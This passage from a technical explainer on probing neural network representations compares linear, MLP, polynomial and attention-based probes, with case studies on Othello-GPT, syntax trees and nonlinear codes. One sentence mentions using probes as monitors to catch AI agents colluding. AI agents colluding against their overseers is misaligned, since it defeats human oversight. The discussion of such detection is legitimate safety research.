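Refunds are easy to detect from the words, and the trained layer merely preserves that information. We would need conditional probing to find out whether the layer also makes it possible to classify emails that are ambiguous from the words alone.

The property about two products is an exclusive-or. The linear probe gets 0.02 bits from the input, 0.56 from the trained layer, and 0.55 from the untrained copy. Random nonlinear steps, without training, are enough to produce almost all of the gain.

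For the matching months, a linear probe recovers 0.05 bits from the trained network and an MLP recovers 0.79. The MLP also recovers 0.80 bits from the raw words, so it compares the months itself, and these results give no evidence that the network does. A researcher who probed only the trained network might conclude that it encodes the match nonlinearly.

For late deliveries, the linear scores show that training made the property far easier to read. The MLP scores alone would misleadingly suggest that the network contributed little, because the MLP extracts almost as much from the raw words as from the trained layer. Sarcasm is simpler to interpret because both probes need the trained network, and the MLP's lead of 0.02 bits is within the margin of error.

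Only the last row supports the claim that training created usable information that a linear probe misses. The MLP extracts 0.60 bits from the trained layer but hardly any from the untrained layer or the input. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this, because the same MLP could also have memorised the raw words. But a larger MLP, or the same one with more labelled emails, might learn to detect contradictions from the words alone, so the claim holds only for this probe family and this amount of data.

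## On what principle should a probe family be chosen?

The controls in the previous section help researchers interpret a probe's score, but they don't settle which probe family to use. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) identifies three principles in earlier work: probes should be linear, should extract as much information as possible, or should be as simple as possible. It adds a fourth, that a probe should copy the part of the network that reads the representation.

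### Linear, most accurate or simplest

Alain and Bengio argued for linear probes because a classifier's last layer, which takes weighted sums and applies a softmax, is itself a linear probe. The network therefore has to make the categories linearly readable by that layer, and linear probes on earlier layers measure its progress.

Researchers now more often justify using a linear probe by arguing that it is too weak to solve the task on its own. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this reason, and reports that nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers did best. This is a fair defence of using linear probes to rank models and layers, but not of using them to test whether a layer contains a property at all.

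*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks that process atomic structures, makes a stronger case against rich probes. The researchers used linear regression to remove information about chemical composition from the representations, then probed what was left for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe found nothing (R² of about −0.003), but gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, reached an R² between 0.68 and 0.95. The study calls this inflation and recommends linear probes. But the regression had removed only the linear part of the information, and the trees found the rest. The result therefore shows only that a probe should not be richer than the method used to remove information.

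The main objection to using only linear probes is that the argument from the last layer doesn't extend to earlier layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that networks represent properties as directions in activation space. The theoretical results it discusses cover only the vectors just before a language model's final linear step, yet many researchers cite the hypothesis to justify linear tools at other layers. Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. The survey also lists properties that some models encode in other shapes, such as circles, and a researcher who tries only linear probes cannot discover these cases.

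The second principle, which Pimentel and colleagues defended in 2020, is to use the most accurate probe available. An unlimited probe would give every layer of a one-to-one network the same score, so this principle is useful only with some limit on the probe.

Hewitt and Liang's principle is that a probe should be as simple as it can be without losing accuracy. But simplicity has several measures, including the number of weights, the number of labelled examples and the description length, and a probe that is simpler by one measure may be more complex by another. Some researchers instead consider every probe on the Pareto curve, meaning every probe that no simpler probe matches in accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues object that none of these measures accounts for how the network itself uses the representation. A probe might easily extract a property that the next layer can't, or the reverse.

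*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) takes a more pragmatic view, treating the choice as ordinary model selection in which researchers try several kinds of probe and keep whichever generalises best. This makes sense for a monitor that has to catch AI agents colluding, because a detector is useful whether the network or the probe computes the information that reveals collusion. A probe can generalise well in either case, so good generalisation doesn't show which of them computed it.

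### Copying the component that reads the representation

Under the architectural bottleneck principle, researchers choose a component of the network and ask how much information it could extract from its input. The probe family V is the set of functions that this component could compute with different weights. For the final layer of a classifier, these functions are linear probes, so Alain and Bengio's argument is a special case of the principle.

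Pimentel and colleagues applied it to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that can combine the vectors of several words. For words i and j with vectors rᵢ and rⱼ, a head computes the score

αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ)

where K and Q are tables of weights. A softmax then turns the scores for each word i into attention weights wᵢⱼ that add up to one. In normal operation, these weights determine how much information passes between the words.

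The attentional probe has the same form and size as one of the network's heads, but starts with random K and Q. Its task is to predict the sentence's dependency tree, in which each word attaches to the word it depends on and one word attaches to an artificial root. The probability of a tree a is the product of the attention weights along its links, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees:

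q(a | r) = ∏ wᵢⱼ (links in a) / Σ ∏ wᵢⱼ (links in a′), summed over all trees a′

Suppose that in the sentence "dogs bark", the attention weight is 0.8 from "bark" to the root and from "dogs" to "bark", which are the correct targets, and 0.1 everywhere else. The correct tree has the product 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The only other permitted tree attaches "dogs" to the root and "bark" to "dogs", with the product 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The correct tree therefore has a probability of 0.64/0.65, or 98%, and takes 0.02 bits to encode. Longer sentences have too many trees to list, but the matrix–tree theorem gives the sum of their products directly.

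Using a large neural network, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attentional probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, or 90%, 89% and 82% of the total. It extracted the most from the middle layers. It did much worse on an untrained network with BERT's architecture. The results for Basque, Tamil and Turkish followed the same pattern.

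They also tested a version with K equal to Q, which makes the scores symmetric, as in several earlier syntax probes. It extracted at most 23 bits in English. Both versions are small and simple, so choosing a probe for its simplicity would not have revealed that the symmetric one underestimates what an attention head could extract.

As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, a probe chosen on this principle measures what a component could extract, but the component may do something else. When they put the attention weights of BERT's trained heads into the same formula, no head produced anything close to a syntax tree. Several heads might produce one together, but the experiment does not show that they do.

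The result also concerns a single head, whereas a real network can process the same vectors further in many later layers. A probe that copied all of those layers would be very powerful, and the original problem would return. Besides attention heads, each transformer layer has an MLP block, which applies a nonlinear function to each token's vector. The architectural principle therefore also supports using MLP probes of that shape to learn what such a block could extract.

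### The probe family as a hypothesis

Hewitt and colleagues deliberately did not name a correct family. In their view, choosing a family V means making a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, and the reasons for the choice must come from outside the theory of usable information. A linear probe tests whether weighted sums of the activations give the property. A probe that measures distances between word vectors tests whether the network encodes a syntax tree as a set of distances. Since a property is always encoded relative to some family, the claim that a layer encodes syntax is incomplete unless it specifies the family.

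Lee and colleagues make a similar demand of claims about linear representation. They argue that nobody can refute the common claim that networks represent some features linearly, because its defenders can always say a counterexample isn't one of those features. Their definition fixes the model, the layer, the property and the data. The layer represents the property linearly if some choice of W and b keeps the average loss of W h + b at or below a stated tolerance. The definition extends to any probe family V if we replace W h + b with a function from V.

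This view requires researchers to state what they are testing, but it doesn't help them decide what to test. It also suits narrow families better than flexible ones. A large MLP can fit almost any relation between vectors and labels, so it hardly counts as a hypothesis. Its success shows that some learnable relation exists, which for many properties was already clear from the input. The success of a narrow family is more surprising and more informative.

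### Families that survive a change of coordinates

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tried to derive the choice of probe family from a general requirement: if two language models give identical outputs for every input, a probe that works on one should have a counterpart that works on the other.

Let h(x) be the first model's final vector for input x, with d activations, and let Λ be the matrix that turns it into one score per possible output. The second model has h\*(x) and Λ\*. Identical scores mean that

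Λ\* h\*(x) = Λ h(x) for every x

Lee and Kondor assume that the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions and that both matrices have rank d. One can then choose d outputs whose rows in Λ are linearly independent, and the matching rows in Λ\* turn out to be independent too. If L and L\* are the square matrices made of these rows, then L\* h\*(x) = L h(x), and therefore

h\*(x) = G h(x), with G = (L\*)⁻¹ L

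The final vectors of the two models thus differ only by an invertible linear map. If the readout also adds a constant to each score, the vectors can also differ by a shift, so the map is affine, h\* = G h + b. The result still holds if only the probabilities are equal, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the output of a softmax.

A probe f on the first model corresponds to the probe f(G⁻¹(h\* − b)) on the second, and Lee and Kondor require the family to contain both. Otherwise a property could seem accessible in one model and inaccessible in the other, even though the models behave identically. Suppose a family contains only products of two different activations, and x₁x₂ gives the property in the first model. If the second model's activations are u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, then x₁x₂ equals (u² − v²)/4, which is not a single product of u and v, so the family fails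 the requirement.

Many families meet the first condition, including the set of all continuous functions, so Lee and Kondor also require the probe to be shallow, meaning that the family consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that the only families of continuous functions that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, apart from the family containing only the zero function. Degree 1 gives the scores of linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of activations.

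The theorem excludes MLP probes because MLPs with a fixed number of hidden units don't meet the definition of shallowness. The sum of two MLPs with ten hidden units each, for example, generally needs twenty. They do satisfy the condition on changes of coordinates, since an MLP's first layer can absorb any affine map.

The probe that Lee and Kondor prefer in practice fails that definition too. A full degree-2 probe on 768 activations has 296,065 coefficients, and they could not train one within their computing budget. They therefore used a rank-1 probe, which allows only one product:

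f(h) = α (v₁ · h + b₁)(v₂ · h + b₂) + a linear probe

The sum of two such probes has two products, so these probes do not form a family of the required kind either, although they are closed under affine maps and are a subset of the degree-2 polynomials. The theorem is therefore a good reason to consider polynomials, but a weak reason to reject MLPs.

On artificial data, probes of different degrees performed as the theory predicts. Lee and Kondor hid two bits in 64 activations and trained probes to tell whether the bits were equal, which is essentially the exclusive-or example from earlier. Linear probes scored 50.1%, and full degree-2 probes scored 100%.

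They then tested subject–verb agreement on three Pythia models, a family of open language models in several sizes. For each word they trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as number and tense. They joined the 30 scores for a subject to the 30 for a verb, and trained a second probe on these 60 numbers to predict whether the two words agree in number. These are the AUROC values in percent:

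| Model | Linear | Full degree 2 | Rank 1 | Rank 1 minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 73.3 | 81.9 | 90.1 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 74.0 | 85.5 | 93.0 | 19.0 |
| Pythia-410m | 75.5 | 87.2 | 95.5 | 20.0 |

The full degree-2 probe can represent every rank-1 probe, so its lower scores must come from training. It scored at least 99.5% on its training data, which is a clear sign of overfitting.

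The large gain over linear probes is not evidence that Pythia represents agreement. To keep the probe from recognising which words came from the same sentence, Lee and Kondor always paired a subject with a verb from a different sentence. Pythia never processed the two words together, so it cannot have compared them. Each vector holds its own word's number (singular or plural) in a linearly readable form, and the probe does the comparison, as the MLP did with the months in the customer emails. The experiment shows what a degree-2 probe can compute from linearly readable parts.

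Another experiment gives a practical reason to prefer polynomials. Lee and Kondor applied 20 random affine maps to a reduced set of Pythia-70m activations and retrained several kinds of probe after each one. Across the maps, the rank-1 probe had an average AUROC of 0.985 with a standard deviation of 0.001, while an MLP of similar size averaged 0.848 with a standard deviation of 0.188. Since an MLP family can absorb affine maps, its instability must have come from training. Researchers who use small MLP probes should probably train several and check that they agree.

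Lee and Kondor prove the exact symmetry only for the final readout and acknowledge that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries. The choice of probe matters most in those middle layers, since we already know that the network reads the final layer's vectors linearly.

Real models are also never exactly equivalent. Lee and Kondor show that a linear map nearly aligns two models' final vectors if the models' scores are close and the readout is well conditioned. However, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models' output probabilities does not guarantee similar representations. The two results are compatible because KL divergence gives little weight to very unlikely outputs, so the two models' scores for those outputs can still differ greatly.

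### Does the transformer architecture favour linear readability?

Linear probes work surprisingly well on transformers, considering how many nonlinear steps these networks contain. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture makes this necessary. They make four assumptions:

- Each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, which researchers call the residual stream.
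- Two maps that read this vector are linear: the part of an attention head that determines what it copies between tokens, and the final matrix that produces the scores.
- The network uses the same weights at every position in the text.
- The output scores are a linear function of the last vector.

From these they derive that any feature decoded through a linear map lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. If the map passes the feature on, there is a weight vector w such that w · h is the same in all contexts where the feature has the same value. The vectors h from two such contexts can then differ only in directions perpendicular to w.

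The derivation is sound, but it proves less than the title suggests. It covers only what Saurez and colleagues call communicable features, which by definition a linear readout can recover. The theorem therefore shows that linearly readable features have a consistent direction or subspace, but not that a transformer has to make its features linearly readable.

In a more directly relevant experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the MLP's input vectors reached only about 20%. With some random starting weights, the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. If a network with an ordinary output layer succeeds, the answer must be linearly readable from that layer's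 input, because the layer is itself a linear probe.

This is good evidence that the form of a representation depends on what reads it, which supports the architectural bottleneck principle. But inside a transformer, MLP blocks read the residual stream at every layer, so some features may never need a linear form there. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features that work through nonlinear gating, such as the computation of attention weights, may be exceptions.

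They also tested whether the vector for a class's name points in the same direction as the vectors for descriptions of that class. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the vector for "France" with vectors for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", for example. The name was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 91.5% of attention heads for countries, 97.6% for animals, 89.6% for emotions and 86.0% for cartoon characters. Many features evidently have a consistent direction, but the test could detect only directions, so it would have missed any feature that the model encodes in another way.

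The final readout may also constrain much of the residual stream only loosely. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that models must represent alternative continuations and intermediate results that never directly affect the current token. The paper suggests that most directions are only weakly aligned with the readout, which would leave plenty of room for such content.

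Training data may also matter. Lee and colleagues describe studies in which a linear map could get from a model's representation of a country to that of its capital, but not from a company to its chief executive, although the model had learned both relations well. Relations tended to be linear when their two terms often occur together in the training text. Nobody has established that this co-occurrence causes the linearity, but the model used the same architecture for both relations, so architecture alone cannot explain the difference.

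### When the linear probe fails and the MLP succeeds

Suppose a researcher probes a middle layer of a transformer for the position of an object described in a text. A linear probe does no better than chance, but an MLP probe is right 90% of the time. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) states the common view that a significant gap between the two probes would indicate a nonlinear representation.

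Someone who accepts only linear probes would disagree, saying that the layer has not yet made the position available and that the MLP probe probably worked it out from other information. They would next try linear probes on later layers. A supporter of maximum information would say that the layer contains the position and that the linear probe was a bad estimator, but would have to say the same about the raw text if an MLP probe succeeded there.

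Under the ease-of-extraction principle, the verdict depends on how large the MLP must be and how many labelled examples it needs. If five hidden units and a few hundred examples are enough, the position is easy to extract even though it isn't linear. If the MLP needs a thousand units and can learn arbitrary labels equally well, its success is little evidence that the position is easy to extract. A researcher who only wants a working detector can skip this question and use the MLP, provided it also works on new kinds of text.

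The architectural principle requires the researcher to specify which part of the network reads the vectors. The final readout could not extract the position from this layer's vectors, so the position could affect the output only after some later nonlinear step had converted it. The layer's own MLP block might be able to extract the position, and a probe with the same shape as that block would test this.

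For Hewitt and colleagues, the experiment counts against the hypothesis that this layer encodes position linearly for this data. The MLP's success is not specific enough to confirm another hypothesis, so the researcher should try probe families with a definite shape, such as distances or angles. Lee and Kondor's theory suggests trying degree 2, then degree 3, and so on until a probe succeeds. If degree 2 is enough, position may depend on products of linearly readable quantities, as agreement did in the Pythia experiment. The model may then represent only those quantities, and the probe may be combining them.

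## When has a richer probe found what a linear probe missed?

The best-known case comes from a network trained on the board game Othello. A linear probe could hardly distinguish black discs from white ones using the network's activations, while an MLP probe could do so almost perfectly. The researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. In 2023, other researchers changed only the labels and were then able to read the board from the same network with a linear probe.

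### An MLP probe reads the Othello board

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their colour on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The enclosed discs then change colour, so a single move can alter squares far from the new disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of the squares played, with no board, colours or rules, and the network learned to predict the next square. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because a copy trained without the games that start with one of the four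 possible opening moves made an illegal top prediction only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty from the vector at the latest move. These are the error rates in percent after each layer, for the trained network and for an untrained copy:

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, trained | MLP, untrained | MLP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
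| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Always answering "empty" is wrong 53% of the time. Training the network lowered the linear probe's error by only 5 to 7 points but lowered the MLP's error from about 26% to 1.7% in the seventh layer. The MLP evidently could not decode the board from an untrained network's activations.

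To test whether the network uses the board state that the MLP probe decodes, Li and colleagues picked one square in each of 1,000 positions and adjusted the network's activations by gradient descent until the probe decoded a different state for that square. They repeated the adjustment in every layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers also receive information about the old board from earlier moves. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. These errors averaged 2.68 per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 other boards, which legal play cannot produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These results show that the network used what the probe was reading to choose its moves.

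### Black and white, or mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda considered two possible explanations. Either the network had a nonlinear code for the board, or it stored simpler properties linearly and the MLP probe combined them. Nanda reports that Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, thought the code was nonlinear, while interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the code was linear and the probe was doing further computation on it.

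The clue was a neuron in Othello-GPT that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and to the reverse pattern on even moves. The network predicts both players' moves, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. It therefore doesn't need to represent whether each disc is black or white.

Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc belongs to the player to move when m = cp equals 1. Multiplying both sides by p gives

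c = mp

Suppose the network stores m and p as two separate activations. A linear probe can read whose disc it is but not its colour, because the colour is the product of the two activations, which is the exclusive-or problem again. An MLP probe can solve it with just two hidden units.

This also explains the size of the linear probe's error. On average, about 53% of the squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colours would be wrong on about 26.5% of all squares. That is close to the error rates on the untrained network.

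In Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, the best linear probe for black, white and empty reached 75.0% accuracy, and the best MLP reached 98.7%. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% in the best layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same pattern in an eight-layer network they trained themselves. Their linear probes had an error of about 25% for colours in every layer, while the error for "mine" and "yours" fell from 9.2% after the first layer to 0.5% after the sixth.

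Nanda had also trained linear probes on only the odd or only the even moves. Each probe read the colours almost perfectly, and worked reasonably well on the other half of the moves with its output reversed. A linear probe can therefore read the colours when the turn is fixed, and fails only when the two kinds of move are pooled. Before concluding that other properties have a nonlinear code, researchers could likewise split the data by a variable that might interact with the property and train a linear probe on each part.

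The new labels also simplified the intervention. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 for no intervention. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

The original intervention had worked even though its labels did not match the ones the network used. The turn is fixed at any given move, so changing a disc from black to white also changes whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. A successful intervention can show that a network uses the information behind a label, but not that it represents the information in terms of that label.

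Ownership is a better label than, say, the output of a hidden unit in the MLP probe, because the rules of Othello define it without reference to the network, and because the ownership probe generalises to new games and supports interventions. This matters because one could object that a suitable choice of labels makes any property linear. The choice isn't always so clear, though. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

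### How much of the board comes from the network?

Some of the board is easy to guess from the list of moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much by training predictors on a summary of the moves that leaves out all changes of colour. For each square, the summary gives whether anyone has played there, which player did and how long ago. Garg calls the accuracy of the best such predictor the floor, and expresses a probe's result as a share of the distance from the floor to the highest possible score:

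share = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg retrained the probes on Othello-GPT and got these results:

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | MLP probe | Share, linear | Share, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for colours is less accurate than a predictor that ignores every flip, so its 74% accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for ownership does provide that evidence. That predictor is also a stricter baseline than the untrained network, on which the MLP probe got only about 74% of squares right.

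The MLP's share of 0.45 for colours looks low because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions. The MLP of Li and colleagues, which had an error of 1.7%, would have a share of about 0.9. With the smaller training set, Garg's MLP read ownership much better than colours, as one would expect if reading colours takes an extra step that the probe has to learn. This fits Nanda's guess that the original MLP probe had computed the exclusive-or of turn and ownership.

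A network may not always use the board that a probe can read from it. Hazineh and colleagues changed the network's representation of the board in one layer at a time. This affected the predicted moves mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Changes in the last two layers had no effect, although the linear probe was near its best there. In one-layer networks they trained, linear probes read the board about as well as in the first layer of the larger network, but changing the representation did not change the predicted moves as expected.

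*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the later research as two steps, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. This fits the first half of a game better than the second. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may have a shortcut for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. Interventions after the thirtieth move still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network does not rely on such a shortcut alone.

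*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, each model had an illegal move as its top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. This extends the original result about legal play to much larger models and different architectures.

Yuan and Søgaard did not use probes, because probes can pick up spurious correlations. They instead fitted linear maps between the final-layer vectors of pairs of models and found cosine similarities of 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the probing results. It seems weaker, since two models' vectors could be similar because both encode the number of moves played or the most recent moves, and the method never tests whether the vectors encode the state of any square. The compared models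 had trained on only 20,000 games, and when trained on that many random games, they made illegal top predictions 27–38% of the time, so high similarity evidently doesn't require a correct board. The comparison also doesn't help decide whether the board is represented linearly.

### Syntax trees as squared distances

A linear probe can also fail because the property is a relation between two vectors. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, wanted to know whether language models represent whole dependency trees. The distance between two words in such a tree is the number of links on the path between them. The structural probe predicts it from the words' vectors hᵢ and hⱼ as

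d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where B is a table of weights that training chooses. The probe thus applies a linear map to each vector and takes the squared length of the difference.

Squaring the distance lets the probe represent any tree exactly. In "yesterday dogs chased cats", the words "yesterday", "dogs" and "cats" all attach to "chased", so each is one link from the verb and two links from the other two. With ordinary distances, "chased" would have to lie halfway between each pair of the other words, which is impossible for three different points. With squared distances, "chased" can sit at the origin and the other words one unit along three perpendicular axes. The squared distance is then 1 from the verb to each of the other words and 2 between any two of them. The same construction works for every tree if each link gets its own perpendicular direction.

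No linear probe on the two joined vectors can do this. Its score s(i, j) is a contribution from word i plus a contribution from word j and a constant, so

s(i, i) + s(j, j) = s(i, j) + s(j, i)

The left side should be zero, because a word is at distance zero from itself, but the right side should be twice the distance between the words. The structural probe avoids this problem because a squared distance contains products of activations. Lee and Kondor point out that probing for syntax, like their own test of subject–verb agreement, already requires quadratic geometry.

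Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. On English news text, this recovered 82.5% of the correct links from the large version of BERT and 77.0% from ELMo. Linking each word to the next recovered 48.9%. An untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors gave 59.8%, so the probe's accuracy did not come only from learning to parse any vectors that mix in some context. Results stopped improving once B mapped the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions, so the probe needed only a small part of the available space.

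Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network to parse more accurately from the same vectors, but they wanted to test whether one squared distance fits the trees of all sentences.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether this probe was still too linear. They replaced its distance with one based on a radial-basis function:

d(i, j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

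The new probe has the same number of weights as the linear one. On vectors from multilingual BERT, it recovered more correct links in all six languages tested. The gain ranged from 2.6 percentage points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil, and in English the score rose from 58.0% to 62.8%. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly, and noted that the probe's formula resembles the one for attention weights.

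The gain doesn't support that conclusion. For a fixed B, the new distance increases whenever the old one does, so both rank pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so the old probe can predict any tree the new probe can, with the same B. The two probes differ only in which B training selects.

White and colleagues describe a likely reason for the difference. The new distance has an upper limit, so training puts less weight on words that are far apart in the tree and more on neighbours, which matter most for finding links. Consistent with this, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances fell in three of the six languages (English, Finnish and Korean). Their linear baseline also fits unsquared distances, although Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances consistently worked better.

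### Two features on one axis

In the Othello network, the nonlinearity came from the label, but a small text classifier from a teaching exercise encodes one property in a genuinely nonlinear way. The classifier predicts eight yes-or-no properties of a short text, including whether it mentions food or a country. Linear probes on 64 activations in the middle of the classifier detected seven of the properties with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For country mentions, a linear probe scored 0.487, no better than chance, while an MLP probe scored 0.987.

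The classifier stores both properties on the same axis. Let z be the position of a text's activations along the direction that a linear probe uses for food. In simplified form, with made-up values, the code looks like this:

| The text mentions | z | z² |
|---|---|---|
| Food but no country | 2 | 4 |
| Food and a country | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A country but no food | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neither | −2 | 4 |

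The sign of z encodes food, so a linear probe can read it. The size of z encodes countries. The average z is zero both for texts that mention a country and for texts that don't, so by the result from *LEACE*, a linear probe extracts no information about countries. A quadratic probe can use the score 1 − z², which is positive exactly when the text mentions a country, and can still read food from z. In the real classifier, the squared position on the food axis predicted countries with an AUROC of 0.976.

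The Othello case suggests checking whether "country" is just a combination of properties that the classifier stores linearly. None of the 63 ways to join two of the other seven properties with "and", "or" or "exclusive or" matched the country label more than 51.2% of the time. Food and countries were also almost independent in the texts, so the classifier was not using a correlation between them.

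The classifier also uses this code. Its layers form a simple chain, so everything that affects the output must pass through these 64 activations, and the final output is right about countries more than 95% of the time. Later layers can compute the absolute value of z with two hidden units, as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

The exercise shows that nonlinear codes are easy to produce. It doesn't show how common they are in ordinary networks, because the aim was to find a property that wasn't encoded linearly. A second classifier learned the same task with a penalty whenever a linear classifier could read countries from two of its activations. It still recognised countries with 95% accuracy. On those two activations, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.52 and an MLP probe 0.97. Texts that mention a country formed two separate clusters, with the other texts in between.

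### Sequences stored by magnitude

A network can also pack a whole sequence into a few directions by giving each position its own scale. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time into a single vector, to repeat the sequence. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, while larger ones used linear representations.

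A one-dimensional version shows why a linear probe has trouble with this. Suppose each token xₜ is either 1 or −1, both equally likely, and the network stores

h = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.01x₃ + …

The sign of h gives the first token. With only two tokens, h is 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 or −1.1, and the second token is 1 when h is 1.1 or −0.9. As h increases, the second token alternates between −1 and 1, so no single threshold on h can give it. The best logistic probe extracts only about 0.007 of the one bit available. In a network with many dimensions, each kind of token can have its own direction, but a linear probe still fails if all the positions share those directions.

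An MLP probe can read the second token easily, but later tokens are harder. The answer for position t changes 2^t − 1 times along the line. A ReLU probe with one hidden layer of n units has at most n + 1 straight pieces, each of which can cross zero at most once, so reading the tenth token takes at least 1,022 hidden units. A recurrent decoder needs far fewer because it applies the same simple operation to each token. It reads x₁ from the sign of h, subtracts it, multiplies the rest by ten and repeats, for as many tokens as the precision of h allows.

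Csordás and colleagues used the same regularity in their interventions. They learned a scaling factor for each position and used it to replace individual tokens in the stored sequence. A generic MLP probe might have failed on the tokens at later positions and led researchers to conclude that the network no longer stored them.

### Several dimensions, no straight boundary, or no information

People sometimes call a feature nonlinear when it merely needs more than one dimension. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, one of the shapes that the survey by Lee and colleagues lists. No single direction represents the day, but a linear probe can still read it from two activations. It can give each day the score

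K cos(θ − θₖ)

where θ is the angle of the stored day and θₖ is the angle of day k. For a fixed K, this is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. The correct day gets the score K and its neighbours get about 0.62K, so with a large K the softmax gives the correct day almost all of the probability.

Whether a linear probe works on the circle depends on the labels it is trained to predict. A yes-or-no linear probe can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because a straight line cuts a circle into two arcs and those three days aren't adjacent. But a seven-way linear probe can identify the day, and adding up its probabilities for the three days gives the yes-or-no answer. A researcher who tried only the yes-or-no probe might conclude that the model has a nonlinear code for this set of days. As in Othello, a better choice of labels makes a richer probe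 unnecessary.

Countries on the food axis are different because the property depends on how far a text lies from zero. Splitting the label into "country with food" and "country without food" helps a linear probe read countries only if the probe can also separate the texts without countries on both sides of zero. A four-way linear probe can do this because the four combinations lie in order along the axis, so each can get its own interval. In the simplified example, the probe can give each combination the score 2az − a², where a is that combination's value of z. So even here, a linear probe would succeed if the researcher knew that food was the property to combine with countries. A yes-or-no probe for countries needs the quadratic term.

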